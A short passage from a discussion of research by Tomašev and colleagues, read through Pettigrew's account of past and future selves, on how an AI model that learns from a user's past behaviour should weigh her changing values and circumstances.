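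Tomašev and colleagues interpret the result in Pettigrew's terms. An assistant that learns only from past behaviour gives all the weight to a person's past selves and none to her future ones. As a remedy, they simulate an assistant that reduces its influence and updates its model faster when its user's values fall behind her circumstances, and the simulated user recovers sooner. A real assistant would have to estimate how far her values were from ones that suited her situation, and judge whether she ought to adapt. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that if the change in her circumstances were an erosion of human rights, a strong pull towards her old values might protect her.
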